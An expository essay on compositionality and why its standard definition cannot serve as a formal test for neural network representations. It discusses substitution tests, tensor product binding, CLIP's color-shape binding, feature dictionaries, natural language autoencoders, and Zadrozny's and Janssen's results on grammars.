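# Why the standard definition of compositionality fails as a formal test

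## The standard definition and what a formal test would have to decide

A language is compositional when the meanings of the words in a sentence, together with the way the sentence combines them, determine what the sentence means. Other systems of representation can be compositional too. Philosophers and linguists use compositionality to explain why people understand sentences they have never met before, whereas hardly anyone understands a new word such as "lugubrious" until someone explains it. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have adopted the idea and want to examine a network and determine whether, or how far, its internal states are compositional.

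The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004, revised November 2025) gives the standard definition, on which what a complex expression means "is determined by its structure and the meanings of its constituents". An expression here is a symbolic object such as a sentence. Its constituents are the parts that have meanings of their own, and its structure is the way those parts go together, which linguists usually draw as a tree. In "book thieves steal", "book" and "thieves" first form a phrase, which then combines with "steal". The string "thieves steal" also occurs in the sentence but is not a constituent.

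Szabó (2008) points out in *The Case for Compositionality* that readers always add a tacit "that's all" clause to the definition, so that the meaning depends on the constituents and their combination and on nothing else. Chess notation shows what the clause rules out. "Nb5" records that a knight moved to b5, but a reader who wants to know which knight has to follow the game from its first move. If the meaning of the entry is the particular move, its parts and their order do not determine that meaning.

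Many writers call the definition Frege's principle. Gottlob Frege held in 1892 that replacing a word with another that has the same reference does not change the sentence's reference, but scholars dispute whether he accepted the general claim. In *Compositionality I*, Pagin and Westerståhl credit Rudolf Carnap with stating it both as a claim about functions and as a claim about substitution. The algebraic form comes from Richard Montague, who in 1970 required the map from expressions to meanings to be a homomorphism, so that every way of combining expressions has a matching way of combining meanings.

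### The definition on a toy language

Suppose a language has two nouns, "dogs" and "hounds", and two verbs, "bark" and "sleep". Its one operation, F, takes only a noun and a verb, in that order, and joins them into a sentence, so F(dogs, bark) is "dogs bark". The language therefore has four words and four sentences, or eight expressions in total.

A meaning function m assigns a meaning to each of the eight. It does not matter what meanings are, only which of them are the same, so letters will do. Suppose that the two nouns are synonyms, with m(dogs) = m(hounds) = d, and that m(bark) = b and m(sleep) = s. By the definition in Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, m is compositional for F if there is a composing function G, from meanings to meanings, such that for every noun x and verb y

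m(F(x, y)) = G(m(x), m(y)).

A language with several operations needs one such G for each. G takes only the meanings of the words as input, so its input is d for both "dogs" and "hounds".

Here are two ways of giving meanings to the four sentences while the words keep the meanings they have.

| Sentence | Input to G | First meaning function | Second meaning function |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs bark | d, b | p | p |
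| hounds bark | d, b | p | r |
| dogs sleep | d, s | q | q |
| hounds sleep | d, s | q | q |

The first passes, because setting G(d, b) = p and G(d, s) = q makes the equation hold in every row. The second fails because of a single entry. "Dogs bark" requires G(d, b) to be p and "hounds bark" requires it to be r, but a function has only one value for a given input, so no choice of G works.

### The substitution test

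Westerståhl states the general form of this failure, which holds for any operation. A composing function exists exactly when replacing parts with others that have the same meaning never changes the meaning of the whole. This condition is the substitution test, and the proof of the equivalence is short enough to give for the two-place case.

Suppose first that G exists, and let x and x′ have the same meaning, and likewise y and y′. Then m(F(x, y)) = G(m(x), m(y)) = G(m(x′), m(y′)) = m(F(x′, y′)), so swapping synonyms doesn't change the meaning of the whole. Now suppose instead that such swaps never change the meaning of the whole. For a pair of meanings (u, v), if F can combine some expressions x and y that have those meanings, define G(u, v) as m(F(x, y)). The choice of x and y doesn't matter, because any two choices differ only by swaps of synonyms. If no such expressions exist, G(u, v)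 is undefined. This G satisfies the equation. Pagin and Westerståhl give the same construction for grammars with any number of rules.

Westerståhl adds the condition that if F can combine certain parts, it can also combine any others with the same meanings. Without this condition, replacing a part with a synonym could produce an expression outside the language, leaving no second meaning to compare. English seems to violate the condition. "Likely" and "probable" mean much the same, but "Jacques is likely to leave" is acceptable and "Jacques is probable to leave" arguably is not. Pagin and Westerståhl avoid this problem by comparing two expressions only when both are meaningful.

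A critic can show that a meaning function is not compositional by finding two synonymous expressions that yield different meanings when the same operation applies to them. Westerståhl takes a classic case from Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof. "A man is walking in the park" is true in the same circumstances as "It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park", so if meanings are truth conditions, the two sentences are synonyms. But when "He whistles" follows the first sentence, "he" can refer to the man in the park, whereas after the second it has nobody to refer to. Truth conditions therefore fail the test. Groenendijk and Stokhof concluded that a sentence's meaning must also include what it makes available to later sentences. With those richer meanings, the two sentences are no longer synonyms and so are not a counterexample.

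So a failure counts against one pairing of a syntax with an assignment of meanings, not against English as such. There were independent reasons for the repair in this case, but the definition does not require any. A meaning function that never gives two expressions the same meaning passes automatically, since there are no synonyms to swap.

### Activation vectors as meanings

When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, apply the standard definition to networks and brains by treating such vectors as meanings. For a language model, the meaning function is then the network up to some chosen layer, which maps a sentence to a vector. A composing function would produce the sentence's vector from the vectors of its parts.

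The simplest candidate is addition. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give a two-dimensional example in which the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3], the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], and the vector for "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. But sums ignore order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" receive the same vector. John Buridan made the same mistake in the fourteenth century when he held that the signification of a complex expression is the sum of what its non-logical terms signify. Pagin and Westerståhl object that "All A's are B's" would then mean the same as "All B's are A's".

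Addition nevertheless satisfies the standard definition. The sum depends only on the meanings of the parts, and replacing a word with another that has the same vector leaves the sum unchanged. But addition gives the same meaning to sentences that English speakers distinguish, and the substitution test does not detect this flaw.

McCoy and colleagues propose a richer composing function, which binds each word to its position (subject, verb, object) before adding the results. They found that replacing the real vectors in several language models with vectors built this way changed the models' behavior little. They could also edit a vector to move "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the model then behaved as if it had received the altered sentence. It is therefore reasonable, at least for these networks, to ask how the vector of a whole depends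 on its parts.

### Why researchers want a test

The main practical reason is compositional generalization, the ability to correctly handle new combinations of familiar parts. In an example from Elmoznino and colleagues, a vision model that represents foreground objects and background scenes compositionally should be able to represent a cow on a beach after training on pictures of cows and pictures of beaches, even if no training picture contained both.

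*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) reported that recognition systems of the time found cows in Alpine pastures but missed or misclassified cows on beaches. For one seaside photograph of a cow, a system returned the labels "No Person", "Water", "Beach", "Outdoors" and "Seashore", each with a confidence of at least 0.97. A natural reading is that the system's representation of a cow included grass.

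Collecting more pictures is a poor remedy because the number of combinations grows faster than anyone can photograph them. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, note that even LAION-400M, a very large collection of captioned images, has few or no examples of plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple". In their experiments, they arranged two attributes, such as color and shape, in a grid and trained models on only some of the cells. With ten values for each attribute and two training combinations per value, a model trains on 20 cells and is tested on the other 80. Adding more values and combinations improved the results, but adding more images of the same 20 cells did not. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that generate images.

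Uselis and colleagues also proved that if the vector for each combination is the sum of one vector for the color and one for the shape, then two training combinations per value are enough for perfect performance on all the rest. They found that large pretrained vision models performed above chance but imperfectly, which they take as a sign that the models partly have this additive structure. The proof covers only one very simple composing function, but it shows that a test of representations could give us a reason to expect success on combinations that nobody has tried.

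Accuracy on new combinations can be measured without examining a model's representations, but a good score covers only the combinations in the benchmark, and a model can reach it in more than one way. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) argues that benchmark accuracy alone cannot establish whether a network has acquired systematic compositionality.

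### Four requirements and four gaps

A test for this purpose would have to start from the data the researcher has, which for a vision model is a table of activations rather than a sentence with a parse tree. Two people who apply the test to the same table should reach the same verdict without first agreeing on a grammar. The test must also reject arbitrary mappings, in which each expression's meaning is stipulated separately, because nothing learned about old combinations then carries over to new ones. Since most real systems lie between the perfectly regular and the arbitrary, the test should also be able to rank them.

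Elmoznino and colleagues, who call the standard definition the colloquial one, find that it falls short on each count:

- **Expression.** The definition presupposes a symbolic expression for every meaning, and a pattern of neural activity does not come with one.
- **Structure.** A sentence in itself is only a string, and its parse tree and parts of speech are not properties of the string.
- **Composing function.** Any function at all qualifies, including one that sends "he kicked the bucket" to its idiomatic meaning by stipulation.
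- **Degree.** The answer can only be yes or no, although human languages seem largely compositional while word meanings still depend somewhat on context.

Pelletier noticed parts of this much earlier, observing in *The Principle of Semantic Compositionality* that the principle leaves open what counts as a part, what a meaning is and which functions are allowed. He did not think requiring the functions to be "systematic" would help, since "one person's anarchy is another person's favorite form of systematic organization". *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026), a study of language models, makes the related point that the principle does not require the function to work locally, from the immediate parts alone.

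Pagin and Westerståhl reject the complaint that the concept is underspecified. They argue that compositionality is a formal property of a semantics relative to a syntax, so the definition gives a definite answer once someone has supplied both. This is true of the toy language, and of logic and programming languages, whose designers specify the grammar and often the meanings. But the argument depends on having a syntax, and nobody has supplied one for neural networks, where the choice of syntax may determine the answer. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that existing formal approaches are useful when the parts and the ways of combining them are already known.

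In 2024, Elmoznino and colleagues proposed replacing the standard definition with a ratio of two complexities. The ratio is based on description length, the number of symbols or bits needed to write something down in a fixed language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that does so given y as input. The instruction "print 01 five hundred times" produces a string of 1,000 binary digits, and a string twice as long needs a barely longer program. A string recording 1,000 coin tosses is usually much harder to shorten. There are 2^1000 such strings but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that short. The program almost always has to contain nearly the whole string. The choice of programming language changes K(x)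 by at most a constant that does not depend on x. A more serious limitation is that no algorithm computes K(x) for every x, although any compression method gives an upper bound. Description length can also measure the complexity of composing functions. For a language with 1,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs, a lookup table needs a million separate entries, while the instruction to add two vectors fits on one line.

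## Finding the expression when the object is a neural state

The toy language of dogs and hounds came with a list of eight expressions, and the meaning function assigned a meaning to each. A researcher who records one layer of a network has activation vectors, which serve as the meanings, but no expressions to go with them. Each vector is a list of several thousand numbers, and nothing in it shows where one constituent ends and the next begins.

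If a language model has just read "dogs jump", a researcher can treat the words of that sentence as the constituents. But no sentence produced the state of a vision model that is processing a photograph of a cow, or the state of a person's brain during an unspoken thought. Elmoznino and colleagues raise this problem for the language of thought hypothesis, Jerry Fodor's proposal that thinking takes place in an inner system of symbols. If patterns of neural activity encode those symbols, someone has to identify the symbols. The same problem can arise with language models, because a model that has read a question may already represent the answer, and perhaps no word in the question has that meaning.

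It makes sense to ask whether a system is compositional once someone has settled on its constituents, as with road signs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a No Left Turn sign has a red circle, a diagonal bar and an arrow that bends left. These features appear on many other signs and contribute roughly the same thing each time, so the circle and bar over a truck mean "no trucks". The encyclopedia says that if thought has no meaningful constituents, "the question of compositionality does not arise". A system without parts neither passes nor fails the substitution test, because there is nothing to swap.

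### Whether the parts must be present in the whole

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that minds need representations with constituents, and that the neural networks of the time did not have them. On their definition, a representation has constituents only if its parts themselves represent something.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's "Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" compares two machines that infer A from "A and B". One writes "A" on a tape whenever "A&B" appears there. The other is a network in which activity in a node labeled "A&B" causes activity in a node labeled "A". The mark "A&B" on the tape contains a mark "A", but the node labeled "A&B" has no part that means A. Its label does have such a part, but the label is there for the reader. Renaming every node would not change how the network runs, whereas changing the marks on the tape changes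 what the tape machine does.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also reject the idea that a representation has constituents just because it is spread over many neurons. The pattern of activity has parts, but the activity of a single neuron in it need not mean anything.

In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989), the philosopher Tim van Gelder replied that there are two ways to build a complex representation. In concatenative composition, the whole contains an instance of each constituent, as "(P&Q)" contains "P". Functional composition requires only general and reliable procedures for producing the whole from its constituents and for recovering them from it.

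Van Gelder's example of functional compositionality uses Gödel numbers, which logicians assign to formulas. If "not" has the number 3 and P has the number 5, then "not P" gets the number 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. The 3 and the 5 can be recovered by counting how often 2 and 3 divide 1944, yet neither digit occurs in the numeral. He finds the same thing in a network built by Jordan Pollack. It stored sequences as activity patterns and reliably returned their items in order, although nothing in the patterns could count as an instance of an item.

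Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted the stronger, concatenative kind of compositionality because they explain what a thinker does by the causal effects of the symbols in the thinker's head. A symbol that appears only after someone decodes it has not caused any of the thinker's behavior. Van Gelder accepts that anyone who gives up concatenation needs another account of how the processing works.

Functional composition seems to be enough for the standard definition. The composing function takes the meanings of the parts as input, and the definition doesn't require the parts to be physically inside the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia likewise allows that thought could be compositional in an extended sense without being a language. But allowing functional composition makes the definition harder to use as a test, because the parts of a state are then whatever a decoding procedure can extract from it, and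 someone has to choose the procedure.

### Two words in four numbers

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) worked out a general way to encode structured expressions as vectors. The work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He describes a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. Leaving the verb aside, the roles in "dogs chase cats" are chaser and chased, and their fillers are "dogs" and "cats".

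Give each filler and each role a vector of two numbers:

- dogs = (1, 2) and cats = (3, 1)
- chaser = (1, 1) and chased = (1, −1)

Binding a filler to a role means multiplying each number in the filler by each number in the role. The result is their tensor product, written with the sign ⊗. Binding "dogs" to the chaser role gives 1×1, 1×1, 2×1 and 2×1, which become the activities of four units. The sum of the bindings represents the whole sentence.

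| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs ⊗ chaser | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| cats ⊗ chased | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum: "dogs chase cats" | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Sum: "cats chase dogs" | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The two sentences now have different vectors, which plain addition of word vectors could not produce. In the first sentence, half the sum of units 1 and 2 and half the sum of units 3 and 4 show who is chasing. They give (1, 2), the vector for "dogs". Half the difference within each pair gives (3, 1), the vector for "cats". But both words contribute to the activity of all four units, so no unit stands for a word or a role.

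This works because of a property of the role vectors. Smolensky proves that exact recovery is possible whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. For each role rᵢ there is then an unbinding vector uᵢ whose inner product with rᵢ is 1 and with every other role is 0. (The inner product multiplies matching entries and adds the results.) Applying uᵢ to the sum of all the bindings cancels every filler except the one in role i:

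Σⱼ fⱼ (rⱼ · uᵢ) = fᵢ.

In the example, the unbinding vectors are (½, ½) and (½, −½). Role vectors of two numbers allow only two independent roles, so a third role would need longer vectors.

A cruder decoder uses the role vector itself in place of the unbinding vector. It recovers the right filler, up to its overall size, if the roles are at right angles, as they are here. Otherwise the result also includes contributions from other fillers. Suppose instead that the chaser role is (1, 0) and the chased role is (1, 1). "Dogs chase cats" becomes 4, 3, 3, 1, and decoding with (1, 0) returns (4, 3), which is the sum of "dogs" and "cats". The proper unbinding vector for the chaser role is (1, −1), and it returns (1, 2), which is "dogs". A researcher using the cruder decoder could wrongly conclude that the network's state doesn't distinguish the chaser from the chased.

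The theorem assumes that the analyst knows the roles. Someone who finds the state 4, −2, 3, 1 in a network without knowing the roles could try (1, 0) and (0, 1). These give the fillers (4, 3) and (−2, 1), and binding each filler to its role and adding the results rebuilds the state exactly. So the analyst cannot tell from a single state which symbols it is made of. A larger set of states gives some evidence. If either animal can chase the other or itself, there are four sentences, and the original analysis covers them with two fillers while the rival analysis needs six. This economy is a good reason to prefer the original analysis, but the standard definition does not supply that reason.

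Fodor did not accept the tensor product as an answer. As Hadley summarizes the exchange, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 with an argument from nomological necessity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and they wanted a theory on which this must hold as a matter of law, not just a network in which it happens to hold. Hadley doubts that any other network of the time would survive the argument if Smolensky's does not. Smolensky later proposed that the vectors encode classical trees, and Fodor rejected that too in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997).

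This objection concerns what would explain a general feature of minds. Someone testing one trained network can settle for asking whether its states have recoverable parts and whether those parts affect what the network does. The editing experiments by McCoy and colleagues show that a part can affect what a network does without being written there as a separate mark.

### Symbols from outside the network

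Most attempts to measure compositionality in networks have avoided searching for inner symbols. Elmoznino and colleagues group earlier work by what it used instead: the network's input, language paired with the states, or the task's hidden variables.

The input text is the easiest choice of expression, but choosing it assumes that the network divides the text as the analyst does. The symbols could be letters, words or the word fragments that language models take as input. It is also unclear how much of the text belongs to the expression. In most current language models, the activation at a word depends on all the text before it, so the vector recorded at "jump" could be the meaning of "dogs jump" or of the whole page up to that point.

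Even a short string has several analyses. Smolensky describes two for "aba". One records positions, with "a" first, "b" second and "a" third. The other records neighbors, so that "b" fills the role of standing between two "a"s. Neither is better in general. An analysis by neighbors cannot distinguish "aaa" from "aaaa". But suppose a network holds the pairs "ab" and "cd" at the same time by adding their vectors. An analysis by positions then leaves it unclear whether the pairs were "ab" and "cd" or "ad" and "cb", while a code that binds each first letter to the letter after it distinguishes the two cases. David Rumelhart and James McClelland used neighbors in a well-known model of the English past tense, where the form of the ending depends on the sound before it.

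Images have no text to divide into symbols, but if a program drew each scene from a list of colors and shapes, that list can supply them. This assumes that the list is complete and that the network's states vary in the same ways as the program's settings. A network could easily respond to the amount of shadow, for which the program has no setting. When nobody knows how the images were made, captions can supply the symbols, provided they mention what the states represent. A caption writer who sees a cow on a beach will probably leave out the direction of the light.

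These choices can change whether a representation counts as compositional. Suppose a vision model maps a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere to the vector (2, 1), and a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere to (2, 3). Three analysts describe the same two pictures.

| Symbols | Picture with vector (2, 1) | Picture with vector (2, 3) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One name per object | REDCUBE, BLUESPHERE | BLUECUBE, REDSPHERE | Passes |
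| Tags, in alphabetical order | blue, cube, red, sphere | blue, cube, red, sphere | Fails |
| One name per picture | A | B | Nothing to test |

The analyst who names objects can give REDCUBE the vector (2, 0), BLUESPHERE (0, 1), BLUECUBE (1, 2) and REDSPHERE (1, 1). Adding the vectors of the objects in each picture then gives that picture's vector. The analyst who uses tags has one expression with two meanings, so no composing function can exist. The analyst who names whole pictures has no complex expressions.

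The tags are a bad choice because they leave out which color goes with which shape, but the definition doesn't rule them out. The omission is easy to see in this case, but an analyst who works from the tags in a large photograph collection may not know what they omit. Passing with object names also shows little, because REDCUBE is a single symbol and "red" is not a part of it, just as "cat" is not a part of "cattle". The network could pass with these names even if it had learned each colored shape separately and its states for red cubes and red spheres had nothing in common.

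### A case with real vectors

This problem arises in practice with CLIP, an OpenAI system from 2021. It consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. CLIP recognizes colors and shapes reliably, but when matching a picture to a caption, it often fails to distinguish a red cube and a blue sphere from a blue cube and a red sphere. Researchers therefore described it as a "bag of words" model.

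*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) traced CLIP's failure to match colors with objects to the comparison between its image and text networks. The image vectors and the caption vectors both contain the information about which color belongs to which object, but the two kinds of vector are not aligned. A researcher who compares image vectors with caption vectors will therefore conclude that CLIP loses this information, even though a small classifier trained on the image vectors alone can recover it.

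In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) tested whether a scene's vector is made up of vectors for its objects. They used captions and computer-generated images of scenes with two objects of known color and shape. They calculated a vector for each kind of object by averaging the vectors of all the scenes that contained it, then tried to rebuild each scene's vector by adding the vectors of its two objects.

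For captions, the sums accounted for 90% of the variation among the scene vectors, or 92% when each object had a separate vector for each position in the scene. For one set of images, the figures were 75% and 84%. Some of this fit is easy to achieve, since a random baseline model reached 47% and 69% on captions and 47% and 53% on those images. Identifying the right scene from the rebuilt vector is a harder test. For captions, this succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 42% for the random baseline and 1 in 160,000 for a guess.

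Uselis and colleagues also used the object vectors to edit scenes. They subtracted one object's vector from a scene and added another's, for example that of an object with a different color. With averaged object vectors, the result matched the intended scene 99% of the time for captions and 86% for the images just mentioned. Using separate vectors for each position raised the figure for images to 94%.

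If the symbols are whole objects, CLIP's vectors look compositional, in about the simplest way possible. But when the symbols were colors and shapes, Uselis and colleagues found that no simple network could reproduce the mapping from a color and a shape to the vector of the colored object. The mapping differed from one combination to the next, as if CLIP had memorized them. They do not think this is inevitable, because models they trained from scratch on enough combinations learned a simpler mapping, in which color and shape interact by multiplication. These models could also handle objects that were not in their training data.

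A memorized mapping is still a function, so if each expression records which color goes with which shape, the standard definition can accept CLIP as compositional under both choices of symbols. A contrast between the two choices appears only when the researchers also ask how simple the function is. Their findings about CLIP depended on asking this at two levels of description.

### Symbols from inside the network

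The remaining option is to extract the symbols from the states. Elmoznino and colleagues propose, in principle, using whichever symbols give the shortest total description of the states, though the methods in actual use are less ambitious.

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of vectors, usually called features, and rewrites each state as a weighted sum of a few of them. The list of active features then looks like an expression, and each feature like a constituent. One feature might be active whenever a picture contains something red. A person or another model names each feature afterwards by inspecting the examples that activate it most strongly.

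One of Fodor and Pylyshyn's arguments applies almost unchanged to such dictionaries, although they wrote before these existed. Some network researchers of the 1980s proposed that the concept CUP is spread over small features such as "has a handle". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that this confuses the definition of a concept with the parts of its symbol. Cups may have handles by definition, but "has a handle" is not part of the symbol CUP in the way that "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary". A set of features is therefore not yet an expression with constituents.

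Representing a thought as a set of features can fail when the thought is about two events. Suppose the belief that John loves Mary is the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}. Adding the belief that Bill hates Sally puts Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient into the same set, which then fits equally well with John loving Sally and Bill hating Mary. More specific features, such as one for being the agent of a loving of Mary, would remove the confusion, but almost every fact would need a separate feature. Similarly, twenty colors and twenty shapes need 40 features if each color and each shape has its own, and 400 if every combination does.

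Dictionary features have one advantage over the old ones. The vector for "red" is a term in the sum that makes up the state, so a researcher can subtract it and see what the network does. This doesn't show that the vector is a constituent, because any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in endlessly many ways, and the dictionary picks out one of them. A feature would be a plausible constituent if it contributed the same thing wherever it occurred. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of earlier methods, which fitted a separate decomposition to each image and so missed the structure that the images share. Their own method learns one decomposition for the whole space of vectors.

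A dictionary also has a fixed set of features and cannot express anything outside that set. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026 and which use English text instead of a dictionary. One copy of a language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector and writes a description. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to produce the original vector. The two are trained together, with a reward that depends on how close the reconstruction is to the original. Since only the text passes between them, it acts as a code made of discrete symbols that people can read.

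Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether such descriptions follow the arithmetic of the vectors. They took word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen" and recorded a model's activation for each word. They then computed king − man + woman and gave the result to the verbalizer, which had been trained only on ordinary activations. If descriptions and vectors correspond part by part, the description should mention a queen. The experiment covered 905 words, 30,176 composed vectors and four language models, with four descriptions for each vector.

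At the position of the word itself, 80 to 87% of the descriptions named the target, depending on the model. The subtracted word almost never appeared, although the two added words often did. "Woman" might suggest "queen" even without the arithmetic, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues looked separately at analogies in which the third word's own vector never led the verbalizer to mention the target. Descriptions of the composed vector still named the target 77 to 82% of the time. The results were weaker at later positions in the prompt, where for the three smaller models the target depended more on the third word.

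This is good evidence that the descriptions track some of the parts of a state, but it leaves the standard definition's question partly open for two reasons. The experiment tested the verbalizer, which maps vectors to text, whereas a meaning function maps expressions to meanings, as the reconstructor does. The experiment also counted a description as a success if the target word occurred anywhere in it, so it did not test how the words were put together.

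A description can also allow a good reconstruction of a neural state by quoting the text that the model was reading. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version whose verbalizer received activations from 12 consecutive positions. Its descriptions copied, on average, 11.2 consecutive tokens (words or word fragments) from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. The researchers then trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of descriptions. It accounted for 64% of the variation among the activations, against about 80% for the full system. They do not consider the copying a major problem at present, because the descriptions still did well in their evaluations. It matters more to someone looking for the constituents of a state, because an analyst who takes the description's words as the network's own symbols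 may only have recovered the input.

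## Fixing the structure

Suppose everyone agrees that the symbols are the words of a sentence. The standard definition also needs a structure, which a string of words does not determine. For example, "big dogs and cats" has two possible structures. If "dogs and cats" forms first and "big" applies to the result, the cats are big too. If "big dogs" forms first, the cats can be any size. The words, their meanings and their order are the same in both cases, so the difference in meaning must come from the structure.

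Word categories also come from a theory. "Book" is a noun in "book thieves" and a verb in "book tickets". Applying a rule that joins two nouns requires first deciding which words are nouns.

Linguists need evidence to settle such questions for English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one test, which moves a string to the front of its sentence. "The boy believed the book fell" can become "the book fell, the boy believed". "The book fell" also occurs in "the boy who put the note in the book fell", but "the book fell, the boy who put the note in" is not English. This suggests that the three words form a constituent only in the first sentence. The strength of the evidence from such tests depends on the syntactic theory a linguist already holds.

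In *Compositionality* (1997), Janssen says that the grammar determines what an expression's parts are. "Mary does not cry" could consist of "Mary" and "does not cry", or of "Mary", "does not" and "cry". He concludes that "part" is a technical notion.

### How far down the composing function can look

Fixing the tree does not settle how much of it the composing function may use. In the toy language, G received only the meanings of the two parts that the last rule joined, which the encyclopedia calls local compositionality. Under global compositionality, the meaning of the whole may also depend on the rules that built those parts and on the meanings of the words inside them.

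Suppose "book thieves" and "biblioklepts" mean the same. "Book thieves steal" and "biblioklepts steal" then have immediate parts with the same meanings, and the same rule joins them. Local compositionality therefore requires the two sentences to mean the same, but global compositionality allows their meanings to differ, because "book thieves" contains two nouns and "biblioklepts" is a single word.

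The global version therefore weakens the substitution test. A critic can now swap only synonyms with the same internal structure, such as one word for another.

### The same numerals under two grammars

Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics* (1994), compares two grammars for decimal numerals. Both count a single digit as a numeral. They differ in how they build longer ones:

- **Grammar ND** puts a digit after a numeral, so 348 is (34)8.
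- **Grammar DN** puts a digit before a numeral, so 348 is 3(48).

The two grammars produce exactly the same strings, and the meaning of each string is the number it stands for. Writing N and D for the values of the numeral and the digit, the composing function for ND is

10 × N + D.

It gives 10 × 3 + 4 = 34 and then 10 × 34 + 8 = 348. For DN, the natural rule is

D × 10^length(N) + N,

which gives 3 × 10² + 48 = 348. But this rule uses the length of the remainder, and a composing function receives only the values 3 and 48.

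Zadrozny proves that no polynomial in D and N can replace this rule. Suppose one could, and fix D at 3. The polynomial must equal 300 + N for every N from 10 to 99, 3,000 + N for every N from 100 to 999, and so on. These ranges keep growing, so one of them contains more numbers than the polynomial's degree. Two polynomials that agree on more points than their degree are identical. The polynomial must therefore equal that range's formula everywhere, which makes it wrong in every other range.

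Janssen also rules out more complicated functions, such as one that counts two digits in the value 48 and therefore multiplies 3 by 100, with a proof he published in 1986. His example uses 7 and 007, but 48 and 048 work too.

| Bracketing | Values of the two parts | Value of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| (34)8 | 34 and 8 | 348 |
| (304)8 | 304 and 8 | 3048 |
| 3(48) | 3 and 48 | 348 |
| 3(048) | 3 and 48 | 3048 |

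The last two rows have the same inputs but different results. 48 and 048 are synonyms because they have the same value, yet swapping one for the other changes the value of the whole. DN therefore fails the substitution test, so it has no composing function of any kind. Banning numerals that begin with zero would not help, because DN needs 048 as a constituent of 3048. An analyst could make length part of the meaning, but then 48 and 048 would no longer be synonyms.

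So the same strings with the same values pass under one bracketing and fail under the other. DN's failure also depends on the meanings assigned to the numerals. As Zadrozny notes, the rule 10 × N + D also works for DN if people read numerals backwards, so that 348 means 843. DN also passes with the ordinary values if the standard is global compositionality. The tree for 3(048) has one more level than the tree for 3(48), and a global composing function can use the tree's depth to count digits.

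One argument for (34)8 as the right structure is that it passes the test. Kracht recommends this kind of reasoning in *Compositionality: The Very Idea* (2009). He counts a language as compositional if it has a compositional grammar, and he uses facts about meaning to decide between constituent structures. By his standard the numerals are compositional. But this method assumes compositionality in order to find the structure, so when a bracketing is chosen because it passes the test, the pass is not evidence that the numerals are compositional.

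### Janssen's theorem

If any grammar is allowed, every computable assignment of meanings to a language's strings is compositional under some grammar. Janssen proved this in 1986 for all recursively enumerable languages, which are sets of strings that some program can list, even if the listing never ends.

The proof relies on letting syntactic rules perform any computable operation on a string, including erasing and overwriting symbols. Janssen starts with a Turing machine (an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) that generates the sentences of the language. He writes the contents of the tape as a string and inserts a symbol for the machine's current state just before the symbol it is reading. Each of the machine's instructions becomes a rule of grammar. For example, if the machine moves right and enters state q₂ when it reads s in state q₁, the corresponding rule turns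 w₁q₁sw₂ into w₁sq₂w₂, where w₁ and w₂ stand for the rest of the tape.

Until the last step, each string has itself as its meaning, so every syntactic rule has an exact semantic counterpart. When a sentence is complete except that its end marker must be deleted, one more syntactic rule deletes it, and the matching semantic rule looks up the sentence's intended meaning. In the toy language, this semantic rule maps "dogs bark#" to the meaning of "dogs bark". No step combines the meaning of "dogs" with the meaning of "bark". No two intermediate strings are synonyms, so the substitution test finds no violations.

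Westerståhl objects that the theorem respects no structure of the original language. It says that some structure exists, and the proof then invents one. Even if the language already has a natural grammar, the invented one does not reflect it. In his view, "without any given structure there just is no compositionality issue", so the theorem gives no reason to call compositionality vacuous. (He makes a similar complaint about a later theorem of Zadrozny's, which keeps the syntax and changes the meanings.)

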